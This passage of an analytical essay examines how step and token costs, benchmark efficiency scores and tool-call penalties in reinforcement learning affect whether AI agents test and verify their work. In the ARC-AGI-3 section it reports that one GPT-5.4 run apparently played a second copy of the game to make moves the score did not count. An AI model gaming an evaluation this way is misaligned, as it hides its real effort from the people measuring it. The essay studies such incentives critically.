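On this benchmark, telling an agent not to write test files can save a lot of tokens with only a modest drop in the success rate, if any. The results don't show that there is no drop. For Kimi, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The two models that had to stop writing tests failed a combined 113 tasks they had previously solved and solved 91 they had previously failed. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

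If Kimi's loss of 13 tasks is real, we can use the inequality to work out when skipping the tests is worthwhile. Kimi saved about 328,000 input tokens per task by skipping them, or 12.6 million for each repair it lost. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, that is a saving of about $6 per lost repair. Skipping the tests would be worthwhile if a failed repair costs a dollar, but not if it means paying a programmer for an hour.

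The study also does not compare checking with not checking. Its count excludes the project's existing tests and any checks that an agent typed directly into the command line, so GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in far more than 2.4 per cent of tasks. The study tested each instruction only once per task, and some of the original runs used a different version of the harness. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may write better tests.

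A more basic limitation is that the task ends once a hidden test suite grades the work. A wrong repair scores the same as no repair, and no customer receives it, so the escaped error causes no loss. The benchmark can show how often an agent's tests turn a failure into a success, which depends on $p$ and $d$, but it can't provide a realistic value for $L$. Bhati points out that a company's work continues through security review, release and maintenance.

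Bhati concludes that the number of tests is a poor measure of assurance and describes a system at Meta that filters generated tests before recommending them to engineers. In one evaluation, 57 per cent of the tests passed reliably, but only 25 per cent covered code that existing tests had missed. Most of the others would probably have added more to $c$ than to $d$.

### Programs that passed their own tests

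A benchmark grades an agent's work regardless of how well the agent tested it, but outside a benchmark, the agent's own tests may be the main evidence that a program works. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. One agent turned each manual into a list of features and a set of tests, others designed and wrote the program, and new agents with no memory of the earlier work then audited it. The agents could not look at or run the original programs.

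One of the ten was *make*, a tool for building software from source code. The new version passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found this out by trying it on real software, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. The failed builds revealed missing features that took about another week to add and debug.

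*less*, a program for reading text files, accepted and stored eleven options but never used them. The fault survived four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. Even hundreds of such tests cannot detect an option that does nothing.

The tests for *make* came from the same manual as the program, so an agent that overlooked something in the manual could leave it out of both. Building the Linux kernel was a more independent check because it required features to work together whether or not an agent had thought to test them. The build used far more resources than the test suite, but a version of *make* that can't build software is worth very little, so $L$ was high enough to justify it.

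Repeated audits were more useful than repeated tests would have been. A language model doesn't notice the same things each time it reads a program, so later audits found faults that earlier ones had missed. In *grep*, a search program, four audits missed an absent option before a later one found it. The audits also raised false alarms. One wrongly concluded that *grep* should reject negative numbers for a certain setting, and an agent changed the program to do so. The next audit checked the manual again and reversed the change, so the false alarm led to two edits that left the program as it was before.

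When the researchers fed the finished programs random input to see whether they would crash or hang, the programs were typically as reliable as the versions written by people, and often more so. But this test came after the extra week of work on *make*, so it isn't evidence that the agents' own tests would have been enough.

These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. If agents' own tests rarely detect the errors that matter, skipping the tests will have little effect on success, and passing them will provide little assurance. The tasks also differ. A repair to an existing project usually leaves most of its features intact, while an agent that writes a whole program can forget any feature.

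### Skipping a verifier

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, measured the value of a check more directly, by removing it and keeping the earlier steps the same. In their workflow, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays five roles to plan a solution, write two candidate answers, verify them and summarise the result. They ran it on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and compared the full workflow with versions that each left out one role.

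| Set of 100 exercises | Solved with the verifier | Solved without it | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | 70 | 24.2% |
| Second | 63 | 61 | 25.1% |

In the first set, the verifier spoiled one correct program and rescued no failing ones. In the second, it rescued two. Chance could easily produce differences of one or two tasks, so these results don't establish whether this verifier helps in general. If we take the second set at face value, the verifier rescues one program in 50 and adds a quarter of a run's work each time. It is then worth using if a correct program is worth more than about twelve and a half runs of the workflow. Based on the first set, it would not be worth using however valuable a correct program was.

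Agreement between two candidate programs is a poor substitute for verifying them. In the two exercises where the verifier corrected a wrong program, the model had written the same wrong program twice. When Xu and colleagues skipped the verifier wherever the two candidates had the same structure, they skipped it in 94 of the 100 exercises and lost both corrections. Two answers from the same model can share a mistake, so the second is not much of an independent check on the first.

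When the verifier was skipped only if both candidates had passed a set of visible tests, neither program was lost, but the saving fell to 12.9 per cent. A test that takes little compute can thus divide the work into groups with different error rates. Deming's rule applies to each group separately, so the verifier checks all the work that failed the test and none that passed.

The visible tests were unusually good for this purpose because they seem to have been practically the same as the tests that decided the score. The verifier's program passed them in exactly as many exercises as were solved, 69 in one set and 63 in the other. A candidate that passed was therefore almost certain to count as correct. The tests for a real invoice system would let some faults through, so the verifier might still be worth running on code that had passed them.

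Xu and colleagues also trained a controller that could keep the verifier and skip the summary instead. They report that it solved the same 63 exercises in the second set and saved 31.2 per cent of the tokens. That saving is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The controller skipped the verifier only where both candidates had passed, which could save at most about 12.9 per cent, and skipping the summary in every exercise saved 17.0 per cent. Together, these savings come to at most about 29.9 per cent.

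## What efficiency scores reward

A business can decide whether an agent's check is worthwhile based on what a step costs and what an error would cost. A benchmark that scores efficiency applies the same penalties for steps and errors in every case, and these may differ greatly from a particular user's costs.

An efficiency score can affect agents' behaviour in three ways. Developers adjust a model or its harness until the score improves. Buyers choose the agent with the better score, so that agent does more of the work even if its behaviour never changes. Developers can also train a model on the score, and the model learns to do whatever raises it. All three can happen without the agent knowing how it is scored.

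### Rewarding one duty out of several

Rewarding one part of a job can make the rest of it worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens to people with several duties. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality if quality is hard to measure. Similarly, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect creative thinking, which the tests leave out.

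One of their examples is a builder who renovates a house. The builder divides the working time between care, $t_1$, which the owner can't measure, and finishing on schedule, $t_2$, which the owner can. The pay is

$$w=\beta+\alpha x,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed sum, $x$ is the measured punctuality and $\alpha$ is the bonus rate. The model assumes that the builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. It also assumes that a renovation without any care is worth nothing to the owner.

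With no bonus, the builder loses nothing by dividing the hours as the owner prefers. But if the owner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, every hour moved from care to speed raises the builder's pay, so the builder moves all of them and the owner gets a punctual renovation that is worth nothing. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the owner can measure punctuality.

This result is so extreme because the two duties compete for exactly the same hours. In the more general version of the model, the best bonus is higher if work on one duty makes the other easier.

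A language model has no working hours to protect, so the theory fits its developers better. Time they spend shortening runs leaves less for making the results more reliable. The unmeasured duty is making sure the code works where the benchmark doesn't test it, such as in refunds when the tests cover only discounts. But the duties don't always compete, since an agent that understands a project well may take fewer steps and make fewer mistakes.

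Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured duties and hard-to-measure duties to different workers. A developer could penalize a repair agent for the steps it takes and leave the checking to a second agent without that penalty.

### Two agents under four rules

A benchmark's score can favour the less useful agent if it weighs steps against failures wrongly, even when its tests catch every failure. Suppose an agent called Careful takes 12 steps per task and succeeds 96 per cent of the time, while an agent called Hasty takes 9 steps and succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

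| Scoring rule | Careful | Hasty | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.96 | 0.90 | Careful |
| Success rate minus 0.03 per step | 0.60 | 0.63 | Hasty |
| Success rate × (9 / steps taken)² | 0.54 | 0.90 | Hasty |
| Steps plus 100 for each failure (lower is better) | 16 | 19 | Careful |

Subtracting 0.03 per step gives the same ranking as adding a cost of 1/0.03, or about 33 steps, for each failure. Careful takes three more steps per task and fails on six fewer tasks in a hundred, so the break-even cost of a failure is

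$$\frac{12-9}{0.96-0.90}=50\text{ steps}.$$

Hasty is better if a failure costs less than that, and Careful is better if it costs more. At 5 cents a step, the $25 fault in the invoice example is equivalent to 500 steps. With failures counted at that rate, Careful averages the equivalent of 32 steps per task and Hasty averages 59. But if someone can recognise a failure immediately at no cost and run the task again, Hasty needs an average of only 10 steps per success, compared with 12.5 for Careful.

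Under the squared ratio, how much failure matters relative to extra steps depends on the length of the task. Careful would score only 0.56 even if it never failed, so Hasty would still score higher with a success rate of 57 per cent. Hasty couldn't gain from adding a one-step check either. A tenth step would multiply its score by 0.81, so its success rate would have to rise from 90 to 111 per cent to compensate. On a task with a baseline of 100 steps, one more step lowers the score by only 2 per cent, and the same check could easily prevent enough failures to make up for that. The rule therefore discourages checking mostly on short tasks.

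### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

A prominent benchmark uses a squared ratio of this kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few keys and a click to work with, and must discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$, the level score is

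$$S=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio of the baseline's action count to the agent's. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The foundation squared the ratio because it considered 50 per cent too generous for taking twice as many actions. The equation in the foundation's paper instead caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32.

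Later levels count for more. If an agent completes the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\;\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

An agent that completes four levels out of five can score at most 10/15, or 67 per cent, however few actions it takes.

The baseline comes from people who had never seen the game, so it includes the moves they used to work out the rules. This avoids comparing an agent with someone who already knows the answer. But the baseline is the median for players who completed the level, and many never did. For example, only 2 of 14 people finished one of the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

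The original rules were stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, at the launch in March 2026, the second-best of ten players set the baseline and no level could score more than 1. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the foundation changed both rules. On at least one level, a blind early choice could rule out the lowest action count, so the baseline rewarded luck. The cap also meant that a player could beat the baseline on almost every level and still score below 100 per cent because of one poor level.

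The revision changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score to 1.15. In a five-level game, an agent that reaches the cap on the first four levels can now take about 20 per cent more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get full marks. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### When reasoning and tool use are free

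Only moves that affect the game count as actions. Reasoning, tool calls and internal retries don't count, so an agent can check a plan outside the game as often as it likes without lowering its score. The squared ratio that gave Hasty a higher score than Careful therefore favours an agent that uses a great deal of computation to avoid a single trial move.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program to simulate the game, checks that the program reproduces everything seen so far, and plans its moves inside it. A helper tool then carries out the plan in the real game and stops as soon as the result differs from the prediction. Rodionov avoids trial and error partly because each action may lower the final score, so the scoring influenced the design. Real actions can also be slow or irreversible, which would justify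 a simulator even if actions were not scored.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) later measured how much this approach costs. One version of the agent kept only a written description of the game, although it could still run code. Another had to maintain a simulator, simplify it regularly and test it against the recorded moves. Both played the 25 public games once at each setting. "Cost tokens" are all token use converted into the equivalent number of output tokens at OpenAI's prices for the two older models.

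| Model and reasoning effort | Score, description only | Score, tested simulator | Cost tokens in millions, description / simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 39.2% | 81 / 148 |
| GPT-5.4, very high | 40.7% | 53.7% | 98 / 204 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 65.6% | 63 / 205 |
| GPT-5.5, very high | 72.5% | 74.8% | 68 / 222 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, very high | 92.3% | 99.0% | 32 / 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | 98.8% | 31 / 103 |

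The tested simulator scored higher than the simpler agent in every row and used 1.8 to 3.4 times as many cost tokens. At the maximum setting, both versions finished every level, and the simulator took 2,353 fewer actions but used about 31,000 more cost tokens for each action saved. A score that penalized token use could easily rank the simpler agent first. The experiment does not isolate the value of testing, because the simulator version also received ready-made templates and the instructions to simplify.

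An efficiency score can also unintentionally leave out some of an agent's work. In an early version of Rodionov's setup, an agent could start a second copy of the game and try uncounted moves there. One GPT-5.4 run appears to have done so, and Rodionov then prevented agents from doing this. A single case doesn't show that the agent was trying to protect its score.

Developers can leave actions out of the count too. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran each game with one model, used a stronger setup to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The actions in the discarded attempt were therefore not counted, although a person playing under the benchmark's rules gets only one attempt.

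### What better models would explain

In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, before simulators of this kind became the leading approach, the two best entries tried as many moves as they could to find a winning combination. The squared score gave developers a good reason to abandon this kind of trial and error, but models had also become much better at writing programs, so it is unclear how much the score contributed to the change.

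General progress was very fast over the same period. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 per cent on the private games used for official scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported a score of only 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent in September.

The best result depended heavily on the harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, compares a standard harness with an adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

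| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The model and the scoring rule were the same in both columns, so neither can explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that an agent that remembers its reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again at every move. The adapter runs saved tokens as well as actions, using 49 per cent fewer tokens where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort. More reasoning also lowered the cost of the adapter runs, presumably because better plans needed fewer calls to the model.

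At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Only a small part of that reduction improves the score, because a level reaches the cap once the agent uses about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline. Greater ability is a simpler explanation for such a large reduction than a developer aiming well below the baselines, though a developer who can't see the baselines for the private games has reason to do that. ARC Prize reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

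OpenAI notes that the models aren't told how the benchmark will score them, but the scoring could still affect them through training on similar games. The foundation suspects that such training happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their colour coding correctly in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This is evidence that the model was familiar with the tasks, but it doesn't show that the model learned to save actions.

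None of these results compares two scoring rules while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would have similar teams develop agents from the same model, with some scored on actions alone and others on actions and tokens. If only the first group built elaborate simulators, the scoring rule would be the likely cause.

The score is also a poor guide to what a result costs. The maximum-effort adapter run covered 55 games for $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra was about twice as efficient as the human baseline by action count, but it cost about 25 times as much per game.

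### Reporting cost beside success

Another approach is to report success and cost separately and let the reader decide how much a failure matters. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued that a narrow focus on accuracy had made agents needlessly complex and expensive. On a set of short programming exercises, simple methods such as trying again after a failed test did as well as elaborate agents at much lower cost. They recommended plotting accuracy against cost, so that readers could see which agents were both less accurate and more expensive than another.

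That comparison would rule out neither Careful nor Hasty, because Careful succeeds more often and Hasty takes fewer steps. A buyer for whom a failure is worse than 50 extra steps would choose Careful, and a buyer for whom it is less bad than that would choose Hasty.

This kind of reporting is now common. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and connects the results for the same model at different reasoning levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one harness at 78.4 per cent for $1,040 and another at 19.8 per cent for $115. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, at 37.6 per cent for $2.20 per task, and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54 per cent for $30 per task. The Gemini system's extra cost was about $170 for each additional task it solved, and readers can use that figure to judge whether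 the improvement is worth the money.

Money is an imperfect measure of effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same overall score. Argon cost $1.99 per task and Astra $3.26, although Argon wrote 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000. Google was selling Argon at half price. At the full price of $3.98 per task, Argon would cost more than Astra, even though neither model's work had changed. Caching can make an even larger difference. In Rodionov's preliminary tests, runs through OpenAI's paid programming interface cost about five times as much as projected because the cache supplied less of the input.

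There is some evidence that developers now compete on cost. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports a score of 20.54 per cent for $774, compared with 8.25 per cent for $5,674 from another harness using the same model. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adopted the PRO-LONG method, which keeps the history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. According to Strands Agents, PRO-LONG used about a sixth to a quarter as many billed tokens as two specialised harnesses with similar scores.

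These examples don't show that leaderboards caused the savings. The developers pay for their own tokens, so they would have reason to economise even if nobody published the cost. Karten's agent also had no access to the scoring method, and its advantage came mainly from using fewer actions.

In the clearest response to a published score, OpenAI changed how its model was tested. After GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI examined the runs and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old context raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so this improved the measurement without changing the model. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder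 of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if developers report the settings and the cost.

A fixed limit on computing power restricts developers' choices more than publishing costs does. ARC Prize sets such a limit in its prize contest on Kaggle, where the winner of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in 2026 used a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. The community leaderboard has no such limit, and many of its entrants build on the largest commercial models.

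## Training agents with a price on each step

A published score affects an agent indirectly, through the people who build or choose it, while reinforcement learning uses a score to change the model directly. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the behavior that led to a high reward more likely. Developers can include a penalty for each tool call in the reward. How they combine that penalty with credit for success affects whether the model learns to drop useless calls or useful ones.

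### Learning from a group of attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat what it did in those with a negative one. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task.

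The simplest reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. A correct answer after three calls then has the same advantage as one after fifteen. Extra exploration doesn't lower the reward, so training encourages it whenever it makes success even slightly more likely. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes this with mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning made a model call its tools more often. Calls don't always increase under such a reward, though. When *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use image tools, calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. One possible reason is that some calls led to worse answers, which a reward for correctness does penalise.

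### Subtracting a price per call

The most obvious way to discourage calls is to subtract a price $\lambda$ for each one. If $c$ is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of calls, the reward is

$$r=c-\lambda m.$$

The table shows four attempts at one task with a price of 0.1 per step. The last column gives each reward minus the group's mean, which is zero here.

| Result | Calls | Reward for correctness alone | Reward with the price | Difference from the mean |
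|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Correct | 6 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong | 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model learns to avoid what it did in the 12-call success, while the attempt that gave up at once is not penalized. A failure scores higher than a success whenever the success takes over $1/\lambda$ more calls, which is ten here. If the harness stops every attempt at 20 calls, setting $\lambda$ below 0.05 prevents this.

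A penalty that low can still discourage a useful test. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of edits are wrong and the two-step test catches 80 per cent of the errors, so it raises the success rate from 90 to 98 per cent if the agent corrects the errors it finds. At 0.1 per step, the penalty for testing subtracts 0.2 from the reward, while the extra successes add only 0.08 on average. The test raises the average reward only if the penalty is below 0.04 per step.

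Even that limit may be too generous, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the rewards differ only in the price of the calls, and the advantage becomes

$$A_i=-\frac{m_i-\bar m}{s_m}.$$

The price cancels out, so a tiny price has the same effect as a large one. If every attempt at a hard task fails, the attempt in which the agent gave up soonest gets the highest advantage.

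If four of eight attempts run the two-step test and four don't, all eight succeed about 61 per cent of the time, and in those groups the test only adds steps. On average across all possible groups, training discourages the test at almost any price per step, provided the attempts are otherwise equally long. The result reverses if their lengths vary by much more than two steps for other reasons, because the test's two steps then have little effect on an attempt's place in the group.

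### A reference point that moves with the model

Multiplying the success score by an efficiency factor prevents a failed run with few steps from scoring higher than a successful run with many. *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OTC-PO, which reduces the reward for a correct answer as the number of tool calls rises and gives no reward for saving calls when the answer is wrong.

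One version, for training that looks at a single attempt per question, multiplies the reward by

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi m}{2m+k}\right),$$

where $k$ sets how fast the factor falls. With $k=4$, a correct answer keeps its full reward without any calls, 71 per cent of it after two calls and 38 per cent after six.

Some questions need more calls than others, and the smallest number that would be enough for each is unknown. The GRPO version therefore uses the fewest calls among the model's own correct attempts at a question as its reference point. If the correct attempts in a group took 6, 8 and 11 calls, the reference point is 6. It drops if a later attempt succeeds with fewer.

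The standard becomes stricter as training shortens the model's attempts, so six calls may match the reference point in one round and be double it in the next. The correct attempt with the fewest calls may also be a lucky guess. If the model answers a question from memory and is right one time in ten, 20 such answers have an 88 per cent chance of including a correct one. That answer used no calls, so it sets the reference point to zero, and every attempt that looks the answer up then counts as inefficient.

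Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3 per cent fewer tool calls at comparable accuracy, and up to 215.4 per cent higher "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. Tool productivity is a poor guide to usefulness because it can rise even when the number of correct answers falls. An agent that gives 40 correct answers with 100 calls has a productivity of 0.4, twice that of an agent that gives 80 correct answers with 400 calls.

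*AdaTIR* (2026) reports larger losses. In its comparison, OTC-PO consistently lowered accuracy, in one case by 14.2 per cent. The comparison allowed only one call per question and used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), so it is weak evidence about long searches. AdaTIR's own method varies the pressure to make fewer calls with the difficulty of the question. On a set of competition problems, it cut calls by 44.4 per cent and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

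### How training collapses to no calls

A model trained with a penalty on each tool call can stop using tools altogether. As calls become rarer, more groups of attempts contain no calls. If each of eight attempts has a 1 per cent chance of making a call, only about 8 per cent of groups contain one. In the other groups, the penalty is the same for every attempt, and no attempt shows that a search would have helped. If all the attempts in such a group fail, they all get zero reward and the model learns nothing from them. The model is then very unlikely to learn to search again.

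*CARE-PO* reports such a collapse in its own reimplementation of OTC-PO. With a model of 27 billion parameters, calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after 300 training steps. A run of 1,000 steps also ended without calls, and the success rate on the training tasks fell too. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse. It is unclear why, but the larger model also trained at a higher learning rate, so each training step changed it more.

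### What CARE-PO charges for

*CARE-PO*, whose diagnosis found removable calls in most web-research runs, sets a separate budget for each task before training starts. A judge model takes a recorded successful run and reduces it to the steps the answer seems to need, and the number of those steps is the budget $B$. The judge also lists the pieces of evidence an agent has to find in those steps. A second prompt checks whether an agent could finish within the budget, starting from the presumption that it is too low. The budget stays fixed, so the standard doesn't tighten as the agent improves.

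The reward is the value the agent delivers times an efficiency factor:

$$R=\big[c+(1-c)\,b\,v\big]\times\big[1+0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\big].$$

Here $v$ is the share of the listed evidence that appears in the tool results. A correct answer is worth 1, and a wrong one earns partial credit $b\,v$. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The cost $u$ is

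$$u=\frac{m+m_{\text{rep}}}{B}+(1-v),$$

where $m_{\text{rep}}$ is the number of calls that exactly repeat an earlier one. The formula thus charges repeats twice, and missing all the evidence costs as much as spending the whole budget.

The constant $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls. The same model learns both low and high effort during training, and a user chooses between them with a short instruction in the prompt. $\gamma$ is 1.5 at low effort and 2/3 at high effort, so near the budget, an additional call lowers the reward 2.25 times as much at low effort as at high effort.

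Suppose the question is how much larger one town's population was than another's in 1990. The listed evidence is the two population figures, and the budget is four calls, for two searches and two page visits. At high effort, an agent makes six calls, one of them an exact repeat, finds both figures and answers correctly. The charged calls are $6+1=7$, so

$$u=\tfrac74+0=1.75,\qquad R=1\times\big[1+0.5\tanh(-0.5)\big]\approx 0.77.$$

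Other attempts at the question would earn the following rewards at high effort, where $b$ is 0.30.

| Attempt | Cost $u$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, two calls, both figures found | 0.5 | 1.16 |
| Correct, four calls, both figures found | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct from memory, no calls | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, four calls and one further check | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Wrong, four calls, both figures found | 1 | 0.30 |
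| Wrong, no calls | 1 | 0 |

A correct guess earns no more than an answer that used the whole budget to find the evidence. A failed attempt earns at most 0.45 and a successful one at least 0.5, so a failure that used little of the budget still scores lower than a success that used all of it.

As another safeguard against collapse, each group of eight attempts in *CARE-PO* also includes the recorded successful run. If most of the model's attempts fail, the recorded run scores above average, and training pulls the model back towards using its tools. If the recorded run scores below average, *CARE-PO* sets its advantage to zero so that training never pushes the model away from that run.

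### Results for three model sizes

The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 300 research tasks and tested them on the GAIA questions. The table gives success rates and average calls per question.

| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
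| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

The 27B result for OTC-PO comes from a version saved before the collapse. CARE-PO's models made fewer calls than the untrained ones at every size, and all but the 9B model at low effort also succeeded more often. The high-effort setting had a higher success rate than the low one only at 9B, so more effort did not reliably improve success.

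Much of the saving came from cutting calls that were plainly wasted. At 9B, the untrained model used all 20 permitted calls in 15.6 per cent of runs, and almost all of those runs ended in a wrong answer. The trained model at low effort used all 20 in only 1.4 per cent of runs, and this drop accounts for more than half of the reduction in calls. Calls also fell by 57.5 per cent on the questions that both versions always answered correctly. But a judge labelled 21 per cent of the removed calls necessary.

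The 9B model's success rate fell more on four other sets of questions, most of which need only two facts. It fell on all four sets at both effort settings, and at low effort the model made about a quarter as many calls as before. On one set, 2Wiki, the success rate fell from 75.8 per cent to 63.2 at low effort and 70.4 at high effort. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, the model averaged half a call per question at low effort and got about 43 per cent right, compared with more than 60 per cent before training. The 4B and 27B models had no significant losses on these sets.

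CARE-PO's safeguards kept the 9B model using its tools during training, but it still answered too early on shorter questions. The training tasks all came from recorded runs of at least seven calls, with budgets of three to five calls. A model that mostly practises cutting unnecessary calls from long searches may learn to make few calls even when there is little to cut.

### Whether the evidence charge protects checks

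The evidence charge covers only what the judge listed before training, and the list comes from a run stripped to its essential steps. A search to check a population figure the agent has already found adds nothing to $v$ and counts as another call. The agent can still gain if the search shows that the figure belongs to a different town with the same name, because it can then give the right answer. If the search finds no error, the agent loses reward even if the check was sensible.

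Suppose the agent has found both figures in four calls and its answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it stops, its average reward at high effort is

$$0.9\times1.00+0.1\times0.30=0.93.$$

Even a perfect check that always led to a correct answer would lower the average to 0.92. A check that catches 80 per cent of errors raises the average only if the chance of an error is above about 14 per cent. With a budget of ten calls, that threshold would be about 6 per cent, but no training task had a budget that large. Checking is even less worthwhile at low effort. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so these averages are only a guide to what the model learns.

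Scoring every success above every failure doesn't solve this problem, because that ranking applies to finished attempts, and an agent deciding whether to check its answer doesn't yet know whether the answer is right.

An experiment with the 9B model also gives little sign that the evidence charge makes agents look further. Without the charge, agents at the low setting made more calls (4.00 per question compared with 3.42) and succeeded about as often. The extra calls were all in failed runs, while successful runs averaged 2.61 calls either way. The researchers kept the partial credit for evidence when they removed the charge, and that credit may already have provided most of the incentive to look further. They did not repeat the experiment at 27B, so it's unclear which part of CARE-PO prevents collapse there.

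The agent still does some checking at high effort. In the clinical-trial search described earlier, it used four of its seven calls at the high setting to check the answer. The prompt for that setting allows extra calls when they are likely to "improve confidence", and each call reduces the reward by less than at lower settings. Users who care about errors can therefore get more checks by choosing high effort, although the reward in this search would have been higher without the four checks.

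### Other ways to price or protect a check

Two other methods compare efficiency only among correct attempts. *Act Wisely* (2026) keeps separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency. Its efficiency reward is 1 with no tool calls, 0.5 with one call and less with each further call. *R^2* (2026) does something similar for models that use tools to examine images. A model trained with it made 15.38 per cent fewer calls than the untrained model at comparable accuracy. If every attempt at a task fails, the efficiency advantages in *R^2* are all zero, so the model is not rewarded for giving up early.

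This keeps a correct attempt with many steps from scoring below a failed one with few, but it doesn't stop the penalty from discouraging tests. Among correct attempts, one that included a test is always penalized more than an otherwise identical one without it. Testing is rewarded only through the accuracy part of the score, because it reduces failures, so whether the model keeps testing depends on how much weight the developer gives each part.

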